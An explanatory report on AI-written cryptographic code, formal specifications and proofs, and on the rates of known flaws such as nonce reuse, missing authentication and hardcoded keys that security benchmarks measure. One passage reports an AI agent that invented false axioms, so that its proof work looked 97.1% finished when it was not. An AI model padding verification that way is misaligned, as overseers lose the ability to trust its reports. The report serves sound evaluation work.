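# AI-written specifications, protocols and proofs that look rigorous and repeat known security flaws

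## What rigorous form shows and what it leaves open

AI assistants built on large language models, which generate text and code from written requests, now write encryption routines, protocol descriptions, formal specifications and proofs in the style of careful expert work. Such a text is a formal-looking artifact, whether or not it is sound. Some of these artifacts repeat security weaknesses that standards, public catalogues or research papers described years earlier. An artifact with such a weakness can still show the usual marks of quality, such as code that compiles or a proof that a computer accepts, because each mark covers only part of security.

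A program can compile without errors and still reuse one random value to encrypt two messages under the same key. Its comments may correctly explain that the key must stay secret and that encryption needs fresh randomness. The code may draw the value from a secure source, and a test may confirm that an encrypted message decrypts to the original. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) reports this fault, which the compiler cannot detect, in one compiled AI-written program.

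The random value is a nonce, a value used only once with a given encryption key. The program uses it for authenticated encryption, which keeps a message confidential and detects any change to it. *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption* (McGrew, 2008), an RFC in the numbered series of internet standards and guidance, requires a different nonce for every encryption under the same key. If a nonce repeats in GCM, one of the methods the RFC defines, the two messages that share it become less confidential and every message under that key loses its protection against forgery.

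The test in the example could not have revealed this. McGrew describes the same round trip, encrypting and then decrypting, as a way to test encryption that involves randomness. He notes that the decrypting side may accept a nonce more than once, so both messages come back intact. The round trip is a functional test, which checks that a program does what its user wants on chosen inputs. A security test would check that an attacker cannot get what they want, which here means checking that no nonce is ever reused under the same key. Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) call compiling and passing functional tests "surface-level signals" in *CIPHER*, a benchmark of AI-written cryptographic code.

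### Four kinds of artifact

Security-critical code is code that protects data or controls access. Successful compilation shows that its syntax and data types are valid, and passing tests show that it behaves well on the inputs tried. Checking that it handles keys, nonces and randomness properly over its whole working life is a separate task. One common aid is a static analyser, a tool that looks for weaknesses in source code without running it, typically by modelling how data and control move through the program and searching the model for dangerous patterns. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public numbered catalogue of kinds of software weakness. Its entry for nonce reuse, *CWE-323*, lists static analysis as a detection method, but only for "some instances".

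A protocol description sets out which messages two or more parties exchange, in what order and under which keys. A complete and orderly description shows that a programmer could implement the protocol, but not what happens when an attacker reads, alters, delays or repeats messages. McGrew's standard leaves protection against repeated messages outside its scope, so a protocol can use sound authenticated encryption at every step and still accept an old message when someone resends it. Such problems can be looked for with a symbolic protocol model, a formal description of a protocol and an attacker that treats cryptography as ideal operations. This simplification makes automatic search practical, but a nonce repeated in the real program may not appear in the model.

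A formal specification states in logic what a program must do. It usually consists of preconditions, which must hold when a piece of code starts, and postconditions, which must be true when it finishes. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, give a small example from the arithmetic behind a widely used elliptic curve. For a function that adds two numbers, the postcondition is

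value(add(a, b)) = (value(a) + value(b)) mod P

where P is a fixed number. The notation removes ambiguity. Whether the formula expresses what the user wanted is another matter, since a specification can be weak, meaning that it also accepts behaviour the user did not want, or vacuous, meaning that it rules out nothing. "Decrypting an encrypted message returns the original" is a precise postcondition, and the program with the repeated nonce satisfies it. Experts make mistakes here too. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, reports that HACL*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux, twice turned out to have errors in the specifications against which its developers had verified the code.

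A proof shows that a claim follows from its assumptions. Proofs about software are usually checked by a verifier, a program that checks mechanically whether code meets a formal specification. Verus, the verifier Sun and colleagues use, turns the preconditions and postconditions of Rust code into logical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver. Within its scope, verification is much stronger than testing. As *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) explains, it covers all inputs in that scope, while tests cover only the inputs they exercise.

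*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) illustrates the difference with Rust code for the hash functions SHAKE128 and SHAKE256. The code produced a few wrong bytes when a caller requested output in several portions that did not line up with the code's internal units. A single request never triggered the error. The AI agent working on the proof could not complete it for the misaligned case and drafted a bug report with a one-line correction.

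A successful proof can still leave security questions open. Sun and colleagues' system completed the proofs for two production libraries, one of them an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher. They describe the result as functional correctness against the supplied contracts (the preconditions and postconditions), and exclude cryptographic security, timing and other side-channel leaks, and whether the contracts were adequate. ChaCha20 takes its nonce as an input, so even a flawless proof of the cipher does not show that the calling code chooses the nonce safely.

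A proof can also rest on unproved assumptions. An early version of the same system reported that 97.1% of the proof work on the other library, curve25519-dalek, was finished. An audit found that 11 of the proofs depended on axioms (statements taken as true without proof) that the AI agent had invented, and ten of these were false for some inputs. Five more proofs broke others elsewhere in the library. The process was more at fault than the model's ability, since the same model later proved corrected versions of all 11 properties when it started afresh. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) examined an AI agent's proof files for hash-function code. All six rebuilt without error. This confirmed that the proofs were reproducible, but not that their contracts described the intended library.

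Mathematical security proofs depend on assumptions in the same way. Bozhko's *Properties of Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (AEAD) Algorithms* defines the standard guarantees of authenticated encryption against a "nonce-respecting" attacker, one who never gets two encryptions under the same nonce. A theorem that assumes such an attacker can be correct and still not apply to the program in the example.

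In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) uses the term "verification boundary" for the line between code with machine-checked proofs and code that users trust without them. The paper lists thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped formal verification in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including a case of nonce reuse, and four were in the verified specifications and proofs. In February 2026, Bhargavan, whose company develops libcrux, wrote that no bugs had been found so far in its verified code. Kobeissi's June revision disputes that. Kobeissi and Bhargavan agree that unverified wrappers and platform-specific code need ordinary testing and review, and that a library's makers should state precisely what they have proved.

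### Coding slips, design flaws and what makes a flaw known

*Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) divides software defects into bugs and flaws. A bug is a slip in the implementation, such as reading one position past the end of a list. A flaw is a mistake or oversight in the design, such as letting software on the user's own computer decide who may see a record. Careful programming cannot fix that flaw, because the user can alter the software. A verifier compares code with a specification, so it is well suited to finding bugs. But if the specification contains the same design mistake as the code, the two agree and the verifier accepts the code.

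Nonce reuse can arise from a design flaw or a coding error. MITRE lists it as a weakness introduced during architecture and design, and McGrew describes several situations that a designer has to foresee: devices that share a key must coordinate their nonces, a key that outlives a restart needs a stored record of the nonces already used, and restoring a virtual machine to an earlier state can bring back old nonces. The case in Kobeissi's list came from a coding error, an integer overflow, in which a number exceeds the range its storage can hold.

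A design flaw is known if a standard, catalogue, paper or product vulnerability report documented it before anyone wrote the artifact that contains it. Several such sources document nonce reuse. MITRE added it to the CWE catalogue in July 2006, and the entry now rates the likelihood of exploitation as high. The entry also cites vulnerabilities in two products, a social networking app whose messages an attacker could manipulate and a Rust package that repeated nonces whenever a program copied a certain object. McGrew's standard has required distinct nonces since January 2008, using the capitalised MUST that RFCs reserve for absolute requirements.

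Documenting such flaws has not eliminated them. Arce and colleagues list problems that their organisations kept meeting in practice, including the incorrect use of cryptography, and remark that many had been "well known for decades". Documented rules also do not apply equally to every algorithm. Bozhko lists some, including AES-GCM-SIV, that were designed to withstand repeated nonces, so a reviewer has to know which algorithm is in use before judging how serious a repeat is.

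### Cryptographic misuse before AI assistants

Programmers were making these mistakes on a large scale well before language models wrote code. In *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013) asked whether code that compiles also uses cryptography securely. They downloaded 145,095 apps from Google's app store between May and July 2012 and found 15,134 that used cryptographic functions. They excluded apps whose only cryptography was in certain common libraries, to avoid counting the same code repeatedly. Their static analyser, CryptoLint, finished analysing 11,748 apps and ran out of time or memory on most of the others.

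CryptoLint traces the inputs to each cryptographic function call back through the program. It flags a key that depends only on fixed values in the code, for instance, because that key is the same in every copy of the app. Egele and colleagues checked apps against six rules already in the literature and found that 10,327 apps, or 88%, broke at least one.

| Mistake | Apps | Share of 11,748 |
|---|---|---|
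| Encrypting in ECB mode, where identical blocks of text give identical output | 7,656 | 65% |
| Using a constant encryption key | 3,644 | 31% |
| Using a constant starting value in CBC mode, which needs a random one | 1,932 | 16% |
| Deriving a key from a password with fewer than 1,000 repetitions | 1,636 | 14% |
| Starting a random number generator from a constant | 1,629 | 14% |
| Using a constant salt, the value that should make each password's derived key different | 1,574 | 13% |

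Much of the ECB figure, 5,656 apps, came from developers accepting a default in the programming interface. A developer who asked for the AES cipher and specified nothing else got the insecure ECB mode, and the documentation did not mention this. Egele and colleagues also blame interfaces that cannot enforce conditions such as "this value must be unpredictable", and documentation that does not explain those conditions.

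One case study covers two years of repairs to an open-source password manager. The first version used ECB mode, and a later one used CBC mode with a constant starting value. The developer then made the starting values random, but took them from an ordinary random number generator instead of the secure one. Each change was an improvement, but all three versions contained a documented mistake.

But the 88% measures broken rules, not whether an attacker could break into the apps. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2022) points out that studies reporting misuse in 87% to 96% of Android apps with cryptography had not examined how valid or severe the findings were. Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities* describes a later project in which researchers took 28 tested apps apart by hand to check whether the reported problems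 were real. Fourteen were open to attack, some only if the attacker first gained extra privileges on the device. CryptoLint could also miss flaws, because it could not examine cryptography that developers had written themselves or compiled as native code.

### Three questions that need different evidence

Three questions about AI-written work are easy to confuse: how often it contains known flaws, whether its rigorous form hides them, and whether AI does worse than people.

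The usual measure of how often flaws occur is the vulnerability rate, the share of generated samples with at least one detected weakness. Manolov and colleagues prefer it to the common measure of coding skill, which gives a model credit if any one of several attempts passes the tests. They argue that an attacker needs only one vulnerability to break cryptographic code, and that a developer without expert help cannot reliably pick out the secure attempt. Another measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks with a clear outcome that succeed against a program. Any such figure depends on what the detector looks for, and a vulnerability rate can count trivial and disastrous weaknesses equally.

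To find out whether rigorous form hides flaws, researchers have to study people who examine or write such artifacts and record what they miss and how confident they feel. Counting flawed samples cannot answer the question, because how often a flaw occurs does not show how hard it is to notice. Manolov and colleagues cite user research suggesting that people with AI assistants may write less secure solutions while growing overconfident about them. This research is relevant, but it concerns the use of assistants in general and does not separate the effect of a polished style from other effects, such as that of trusting the tool or not having written the code oneself.

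Comparing AI with people requires giving both the same tasks and checking their code with the same detector. The Android study cannot provide the human results for that comparison because it counted whole apps, each with many opportunities to break a rule, whereas tests of AI models mostly count short samples. The apps' developers were also working in 2012 with an interface whose default was insecure. A rate above or below 88% for AI-written samples would therefore not show whether AI or people program more carefully.

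## How often AI-written code contains catalogued weaknesses

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, while it was in technical preview. They gave it 89 unfinished programs and requested up to 25 completions of each. About 40% of the 1,689 valid programs it produced contained the weakness that the researchers were looking for. Studies of AI-written code often start from this figure.

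The researchers wrote the exercises so that a naive working answer could be insecure. Some, for example, required a database query that includes text from a user. If the program handles that text carelessly, an attacker can include database commands in it, a weakness called SQL injection. The researchers checked each program only for the CWE entry behind its exercise, using GitHub's static analyser CodeQL where possible and judging the rest themselves. They counted doubtful cases as safe and did not test whether the programs worked. The choice of exercises therefore raises the measured rate of weaknesses, while the narrow check lowers it, both by unknown amounts.

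The figure also pools three experiments, with vulnerability rates of 44% across 18 weaknesses from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous, 37% across variations on one database exercise and 28% for hardware designs. Rates for individual weaknesses varied more widely. In exercises on storing credentials, 40 of 61 programs protected them poorly, often by hashing passwords with MD5, an algorithm already known to be insecure.

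### Scans of newer models

Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, has tested successive generations of models on the same 80 tasks, five for each pairing of four programming languages with four weaknesses. In each task, a model completes a function from a comment that describes what the function should do but does not mention security. Both a secure and an insecure version would work. Veracode's own static analyser then checks the result for known weaknesses.

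Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models, or a vulnerability rate of 44%. Of the 11 models new to that edition, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%. The average pass rate has hardly changed since the first report in 2025. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* put it at 55% and reported that the share of samples with valid syntax had risen from about 50% to over 95% since 2023.

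Models can differ in how securely they write code even when the average is flat, because the average mixes small models with the most capable ones. In the spring update, OpenAI's GPT-5 models with extended reasoning scored 70% to 72%, higher than GPT-5.5 did later. The 2026 figures in Underhill (2026), *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, vary much more between weaknesses than between models.

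| Weakness | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Broken or risky cryptographic algorithm | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting, where a web page runs code that an attacker supplied | 15% |
| Log injection, where an attacker writes false entries into a program's records | 12% |

Python code passed 63% of the time and Java code only 30%. The test uses the same mix of weaknesses for every language, so the mix cannot explain Java's low score. Each weakness has the same number of tasks, so the four rates in the table should average to the headline figure of 56%, but they average 49%. Presumably the table and the headline figure cover different sets of models.

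IOActive, a security consultancy, tested a much wider range of weaknesses. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) describes the test, which used 730 prompts worded like ordinary developer requests and covered 27 programming and configuration languages. IOActive gave the prompts to 23 models and several coding applications built on such models, for a total of 27 configurations. Each of the 19,710 code samples was scored by 72 automated detectors, with two points for adequate protection, one for partial protection and zero otherwise. About 53% of the samples received two points and 32% received zero. The report gives the average score as 58.1%, 58.9% and 59.8% in different places. This average includes partial credit, so it is not a pass rate.

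IOActive relied on the detectors alone to avoid disagreement between human judges, so nobody confirmed that the flagged code was open to attack. The ranking is odd in places. StarCoder2, a small open model, scored 62.8% against 59.5% for GPT-5.4, and the old GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Claude Opus 4.6. Perhaps secure coding has not improved with general ability, as Veracode also argues, or perhaps the detectors respond to something else, such as how much code a model writes. The surrounding application made a larger difference. GPT-5.4 scored 78.7% inside OpenAI's Codex app, and 83.8% with an added security module.

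A smaller study shows that human review can eliminate most of what scanners report. In *AI-Generated Code Security Study 2026*, Cankurt (2026) sent 89 prompts for Python and JavaScript code to six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts described routine tasks, such as a login form or a file upload, and did not mention security. Five open-source scanners reported 1,173 separate problems in the 534 samples. Cankurt then checked the reports against the code and rejected 998 of them, or 85%. In one type of false alarm, a scanner flagged correctly implemented AES-256-GCM encryption as weak.

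The remaining 175 findings were in 25.1% of the samples, with rates from 19.1% for GPT-5.2 to 29.2% for three of the other models. This count is conservative because Cankurt classed borderline cases as false alarms and because all five scanners probably missed some weaknesses, given that 137 of the 175 confirmed ones were each flagged by only one scanner.

### Attacks on the finished program

Running a program and attacking it tests its security more directly than scanning does. Tenzai, an AI security startup, did this with partly reassuring results. It had five coding agents build the same three web applications. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* lists the agents, which are AI systems that write files, run commands and correct their own work, as Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Replit and Devin. The prompts specified the functions and technology in detail but gave no security guidelines.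 Tenzai tested the applications with three static analysers and attacks by AI agents, and people verified every finding.

According to the abstract of the team's talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026), the 15 applications contained 70 vulnerabilities but no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting. The agents consistently used a standard technique that keeps user text separate from database commands. They often failed to clean user input for web pages, but their frameworks made the omission harmless. The frameworks' protection may explain part of the gap between Tenzai's result and Veracode's 15% pass rate for cross-site scripting, since a function tested on its own has no framework to protect it.

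The agents did much worse at authorization, the rules about which user may do what. They handled basic rules reasonably well but failed as the logic grew more complex, even though the prompts described it clearly. They also left out protections that nobody had requested, such as a limit on login attempts. IOActive also found rate limits missing in 98.8% of the samples that needed them. Tenzai's researcher Ori David told Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*, that no tool had won.

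Fifteen applications are too few to show that agents have stopped making injection mistakes. In October 2026, Wu, Ge and colleagues tested six agents on 150 real vulnerabilities in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. Of these, 115 came from public records and 35 from Java applications at the companies of five security experts. For each vulnerability, the researchers removed the vulnerable code and asked the agent to rebuild it at three scales: a function, a file, or a large part of the project. The instructions described only what the code should do. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and attacked it while it was running.

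Five of the six agents produced working code on about 90% of the 450 tasks. The best of them, running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1%, so roughly seven in ten of its working programs still had the vulnerability. The others produced working and secure code on 16.4% to 24.7% of tasks.

A program with such a weakness can look careful. In one example, an agent running the model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a component that imports uploaded files. It read 11 related files, wrote 207 lines, compiled the project and wrote 33 checks. The checks exposed an unrelated fault, which the agent fixed. The component passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the uploads with a parser in its unsafe default setting. MITRE catalogues this mistake as CWE-502, unsafe handling of data from an untrusted source. Agents running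 Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe setting for the same task.

Across all six agents, 34% of attempts succeeded on tasks involving memory errors, 24% on injection and 18% on access control. The agents did worst when the program needed a policy that the instructions did not state, succeeding in 2.4% of attempts where the code had to refuse to contact certain addresses and 0.7% where it had to withhold certain data. The weakness in access control agrees with Tenzai's finding, but the injection result does not support a general claim that agents have mastered injection.

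These numbers describe difficult cases, because Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured vulnerabilities whose fixes touched many files and lines in large projects. Several of them work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model helped write the tests and was one of the six models evaluated, though it ranked in the middle.

Other attack-based tests built from real mistakes have similar results. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* used 186 tasks in which human developers had introduced a vulnerability. An agent with Claude 4 Sonnet solved 57% of them correctly and 11.8% securely. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, from another security vendor, listed 21 combinations of agent and model in spring 2026. The best reached 84.9% for function and 24% for security. Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* reports a later leader and explains that the ranking leaves out tasks whose published solution a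 model may have memorised.

The results look much better on ordinary tasks. *BaxBench* (2025) has models build 28 kinds of server application, such as a forum or a shopping cart, and then attacks the programs. In a small BaxBench run reported in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), 17 of 26 working programs withstood every attack. In two further runs with an agent, 16 of 23 and 18 of 24 did. Across the three runs, 65% to 75% of working programs were secure, compared with less than 30% for the best agent in the October benchmark.

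### Why the rates cannot be averaged

Cankurt found a confirmed weakness in 25.1% of samples. Wu and colleagues report the same figure, but theirs is the share of tasks that the best agent completed both correctly and securely.

| Study | What it counts | Who or what decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Completions with one particular weakness | CodeQL and the researchers | About 40% |
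| Veracode | Functions with a detected weakness | The firm's own scanner | 44% |
| Flood | Samples without meaningful protection | 72 automated detectors | 31.6% |
| Cankurt | Samples with a confirmed weakness | Five scanners, then human review | 25.1% |
| Tenzai, at AppSec Day Israel | Vulnerabilities in 15 applications | Scanners, attacks and human review | 70 |
| Wu and colleagues | Tasks with working and secure code, best agent | Functional tests and attacks | 25.1% |

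The choice of tasks probably has the largest effect on these rates. Veracode's average combines two weaknesses that models usually avoid with two that they usually do not, so replacing one of the four could change the average by many percentage points. None of these task collections is a random sample of what developers request, so a rate of 44% does not mean that 44% of the AI-written code in use is vulnerable.

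Studies also differ in whether they count single functions or whole applications. Amplifying's *AI Security Decisions* instead counted security requirements, and two agents met about 84% of the main ones. An application that meets most of its requirements could still count as vulnerable in a study where one weakness is enough.

Detection errors can also look like differences in the code. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, scanned 400 web applications that two agents had built. Static analysis reported 7.3 problems per application for Node.js, a JavaScript platform, and 0.6 for PHP. But the dedicated PHP scanner found only four problems in 60 applications, and no tool checked their third-party packages for known vulnerabilities. Andročec warns that the absolute number of findings has no clear meaning, and uses the counts only to compare prompts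 under identical scans.

Testing code with attacks produces fewer false alarms than scanning it. An audit in *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) found one unsound test among 71 automatically written attacks, although it judged that attacks which exhaust a server's resources often prove little. But an attack test can find only the weaknesses it tries to exploit. Pattern-matching scanners also tend to miss flaws in logic and authorization. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes research by the security firm DryRun in which many of the agents' flaws were of these kinds. Scanner-based rates may therefore be too high for simple coding slips and too low for design flaws.

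The same model can also score very differently depending on the prompt and the surrounding code. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's result rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts that compiled and withstood the attack fell from 91% with secure examples to 42% with insecure ones. All five models in the experiment, including the newer GPT-6 Astra, lost at least 25 percentage points.

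Results also vary by chance. IOActive ran 20 models five times each on the same prompts, at a setting that makes output more varied. Overall scores stayed fairly stable, but in 13.8% of individual tests a model earned full marks in one run and zero in another. Cankurt and Wu and colleagues allowed one attempt per task, which is enough for an average but gives little information about any one prompt.

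None of these studies gave the same tasks to human programmers. The benchmarks that start from real vulnerabilities can't supply that comparison, because the researchers chose cases where the original, human-written code was vulnerable, so the human success rate is zero by design. An agent that avoids a quarter of the mistakes could therefore be better or worse than a typical programmer.

The results on cryptography are hard to interpret from category labels alone. Veracode reports that 87% of samples avoid broken algorithms, while IOActive classes 70.2% of the 756 samples in its "insecure crypto" category as vulnerable. Cankurt confirmed only three cryptographic failures among 175 findings, but warns that static analysis has trouble with design-level flaws. Wu and colleagues' eight families of weaknesses do not include cryptography. Veracode's category covers the choice of algorithm and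 leaves out mistakes such as nonce reuse. Measuring those mistakes requires tests built for cryptographic code, such as CIPHER.

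## How often AI-written cryptographic code is misused or incomplete

CIPHER tests for many kinds of cryptographic mistake in Python code, including nonce reuse. Manolov and colleagues wrote its 150 programming tasks, partly with a language model. One task is to encrypt and store a message, and another is to check the certificates that prove a server's identity. Each task has three wordings that describe the same function. The neutral wording specifies production-ready code and does not mention security. The secure wording lists good practices as requirements and forbids known mistakes. The insecure wording includes plausible but bad advice, such as switching off certificate checks for compatibility.

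Seven models answered each of the 450 prompts five times, producing 15,750 programs. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged each program. It received the code with numbered lines and a list of 58 types of weakness in 17 categories, and had to quote the lines that supported each finding. The researchers ran GPT-4o several times on every program and kept the majority verdict.

| Model | Insecure wording | Neutral wording | Secure wording | All prompts |
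|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9% | 90.2% | 88.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.5% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 81.7% | 76.1% | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 84.5% | 71.3% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 65.3% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 68.8% | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 62.9% | 53.7% | 51.3% | 56.0% |
| All seven models | 76.9% | 74.2% | 71.7% | |

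The percentages are vulnerability rates, so even the best model produced a detected weakness in more than half of its programs. The last column includes the prompts with bad advice, and it counts a weakness even when the model introduced it by doing what the user asked. The neutral column better reflects ordinary requests, but it supports much the same conclusion.

The wording of the prompt made little difference. Replacing bad advice with good lowered the combined rate by about five percentage points, and only three of the seven models improved at both steps. GPT-5.1 Codex did better with bad advice than with good. Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Manolov and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if every program were an independent trial, but five answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the true margins are wider.

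### The named weakness disappears and others remain

Each CIPHER task has a target weakness. Manolov and colleagues wrote a secure sample solution, then made the smallest change that introduced the weakness while keeping the program's intended function. The secure wording of the prompt includes an instruction to avoid that weakness, and they report that models often avoided it. But many of the resulting programs had other weaknesses not mentioned in the prompt.

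Suppose a prompt requires a fresh random starting value for every encryption. The model supplies one but encrypts the message without authentication, so the recipient cannot tell whether someone has altered it. This program is safer than one that lacks both protections, but CIPHER counts each as one vulnerable program. A vulnerability rate therefore does not show partial improvement, although the remaining fault may still be enough to defeat the encryption.

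Missing authentication was by far the most common finding. The next table shows the total reports for six types of weakness across all seven models.

| Weakness | Range per model | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption or message handling without authentication | 405–789 | 4,332 |
| Key written into the code | 88–395 | 1,459 |
| Weak method of deriving a key from a password | 37–229 | 713 |
| Predictable salt or nonce | 26–172 | 707 |
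| Nonce reuse | 5–80 | 255 |
| Outdated hash function (MD5 or SHA-1) | 4–80 | 206 |

Missing authentication made up about a quarter of the roughly 17,000 weaknesses the judge reported. Outdated hash functions, the mistake a simple scanner finds most easily, made up little more than 1%. These totals do not show which weaknesses are harder to avoid, because the tasks gave some weaknesses more opportunities to occur than others.

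### What the judge counts

CIPHER counts the omission of a necessary security step as a flaw. This is reasonable for code requested for production, but a short function may belong to a larger program that does the check elsewhere. The scoring rules excuse an omission if the prompt assigns the step elsewhere. But according to the judge's published instructions, it received only the code and the list of weaknesses, so it is unclear how it could have applied this exception. The instructions also specifically told the judge to flag missing authentication, which may have raised the count of the most common finding.

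Manolov and colleagues checked the judge on 210 programs and found it 85.65% accurate. About 13% of its positive findings were wrong, and it missed about 15% of the real weaknesses. These errors roughly cancel out, so the overall level may be about right if the 210 programs were typical. They made up only 1.3% of the total. Manolov and colleagues give the share as 9.33%, which would be correct only if the total were one model's 2,250 programs.

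Comparisons between models are less certain than the overall rates. Manolov and colleagues argue that using GPT-4o to judge every model's code mainly affects the absolute rates and doesn't change the ranking. That holds only if GPT-4o makes the same mistakes with every model's code, and they concede that it may share blind spots with the other GPT models.

The ranking is a reason for caution because Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small open model with about seven billion parameters, scored best, even though GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are far better at programming. Qwen had almost as many findings for missing authentication as Claude, 615 to 627. Claude's higher total came from other weaknesses, such as poor key derivation, where it had 229 findings to Qwen's 37, and keys written into the code, where it had 266 to Qwen's 88.

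One possible explanation is that Claude wrote longer programs with more parts, such as password handling and key storage, and each extra part gave the judge more to criticise. CIPHER does not report program length, so this is a guess. It also does not run the programs, which means that one that does very little, or does not work at all, can receive a clean result.

A different test suggests that Qwen's model may really write relatively secure code for its size. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five small models made a particular cryptographic decision securely, such as using a random key instead of a fixed one. Each model wrote 6,000 programs across four programming languages and ten kinds of mistake. Before the researchers tried to improve them, the models chose securely in 46% to 64% of programs, and Qwen2.5 Coder 7B did best.

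Only 51% of Qwen's programs were both secure in that respect and structurally valid, meaning they could be parsed or compiled and contained the required operations. Qwen would have scored 64% on a measure that, like CIPHER's, ignores whether the code works. The test included no large models, so it can't show whether Qwen's better result than GPT-5.1 was justified.

### Authenticated encryption in Rust

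Elsayed and colleagues left the models fewer decisions to make. Every prompt named the algorithm and the software library and asked for a complete Rust program that encrypts and decrypts. Both algorithms, AES-256-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, provide authenticated encryption, so a program that follows the prompt gets authentication automatically. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder each wrote ten programs for every combination of the two algorithms and four prompt styles, for a total of 240.

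Only 56 of the 240 programs (23.3%) compiled. The researchers examined these with an analyser they had built for cryptographic Rust code, and it found weaknesses in 32 of them (57%). All 32 had error handling that makes the program stop abruptly when a cryptographic operation fails. In a server, this could let someone interrupt the service by sending a damaged message. The researchers rate the problem as medium severity. The 57% therefore mostly measures something different from CIPHER's similar figure.

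Only two of the compiled programs, both from Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a critical weakness. One reused a nonce, as described earlier, and the other had its key written into the code. The rate of critical misuse was 3.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0% to 12.1%.

Part of the gap between 3.6% and CIPHER's rates must come from differences in the tasks. When a prompt specifies authenticated encryption and a suitable library, the model doesn't have to make the decision that most often went wrong in CIPHER. The Rust analyser also has only nine rules, while CIPHER's judge covers 58 types of weakness, and it checked only the minority of programs that compiled.

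The sample is less informative than its size suggests because ten programs from one prompt may be close copies. Elsayed and colleagues chose a setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible. For example, all ten AES programs that GPT-4o wrote for one of the prompts compiled, while none of its ChaCha20 programs compiled for any prompt. None of DeepSeek Coder's ChaCha20 programs compiled either, so its lack of critical weaknesses cannot be compared fairly with Gemini's two.

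#### Why the compiler accepts a repeated nonce

In these libraries, Rust's compiler checks that keys and nonces have the right size. It can't detect that a program has reused a nonce, because each encryption call is valid by itself and the libraries' data types don't record whether an earlier call used the same nonce.

The faulty program encrypted a message and later encrypted it again with additional data attached. Elsayed and colleagues found the reused nonce with an analyser that records which variable each encryption call uses as its nonce. The analyser reports a problem if two calls use the same variable and the code between them does not fill it with new random bytes. It also checks for loops that encrypt repeatedly without generating new random bytes.

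CodeQL, the general static analyser that Pearce and colleagues used in 2021, missed both critical weaknesses. It raised two false alerts, both in the same program. The program created an array of zeros to hold its nonce and immediately overwrote the zeros with secure random bytes, which is standard practice in Rust. CodeQL did not connect the two steps and treated the zeros as a fixed nonce.

The comparison shows that CodeQL's ready-made Rust rules were a poor fit for this code, but not that its underlying method is unsuitable, because the researchers wrote their own analyser for the mistakes they expected and wrote no equivalent rules for CodeQL. They acknowledge that custom rules might have helped.

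On 20 test cases translated from a Java benchmark, their analyser found 14 of 18 mistakes and raised no false alarms on the two secure programs. It reads one file at a time and matches patterns in the text, so it missed keys and starting values that reached the encryption call indirectly. A clean result would therefore be weak evidence that a larger project is free of these mistakes, because keys in larger projects often pass through several files.

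#### Reasoning before writing

In one of the four prompt styles, the model had to answer three short questions before writing any code, including what the encryption method's most critical security requirement was and how to generate keys and nonces safely. This is a version of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The technique often helps with mathematical problems, but here it had the worst results.

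| Prompt style | Programs that compiled, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 21 |
| Request listing mistakes to avoid and functions to use | 17 |
| Request with general requirements | 14 |
| Questions about security first | 4 |

In 82.1% of the failures that followed the security questions, the program called cryptographic functions that Elsayed and colleagues classed as non-existent. Some of these failures may instead have involved a real function that the model called incorrectly. One of their examples is generate_nonce, but their own prompt recommends a function of that name, and the program with the repeated nonce used one successfully.

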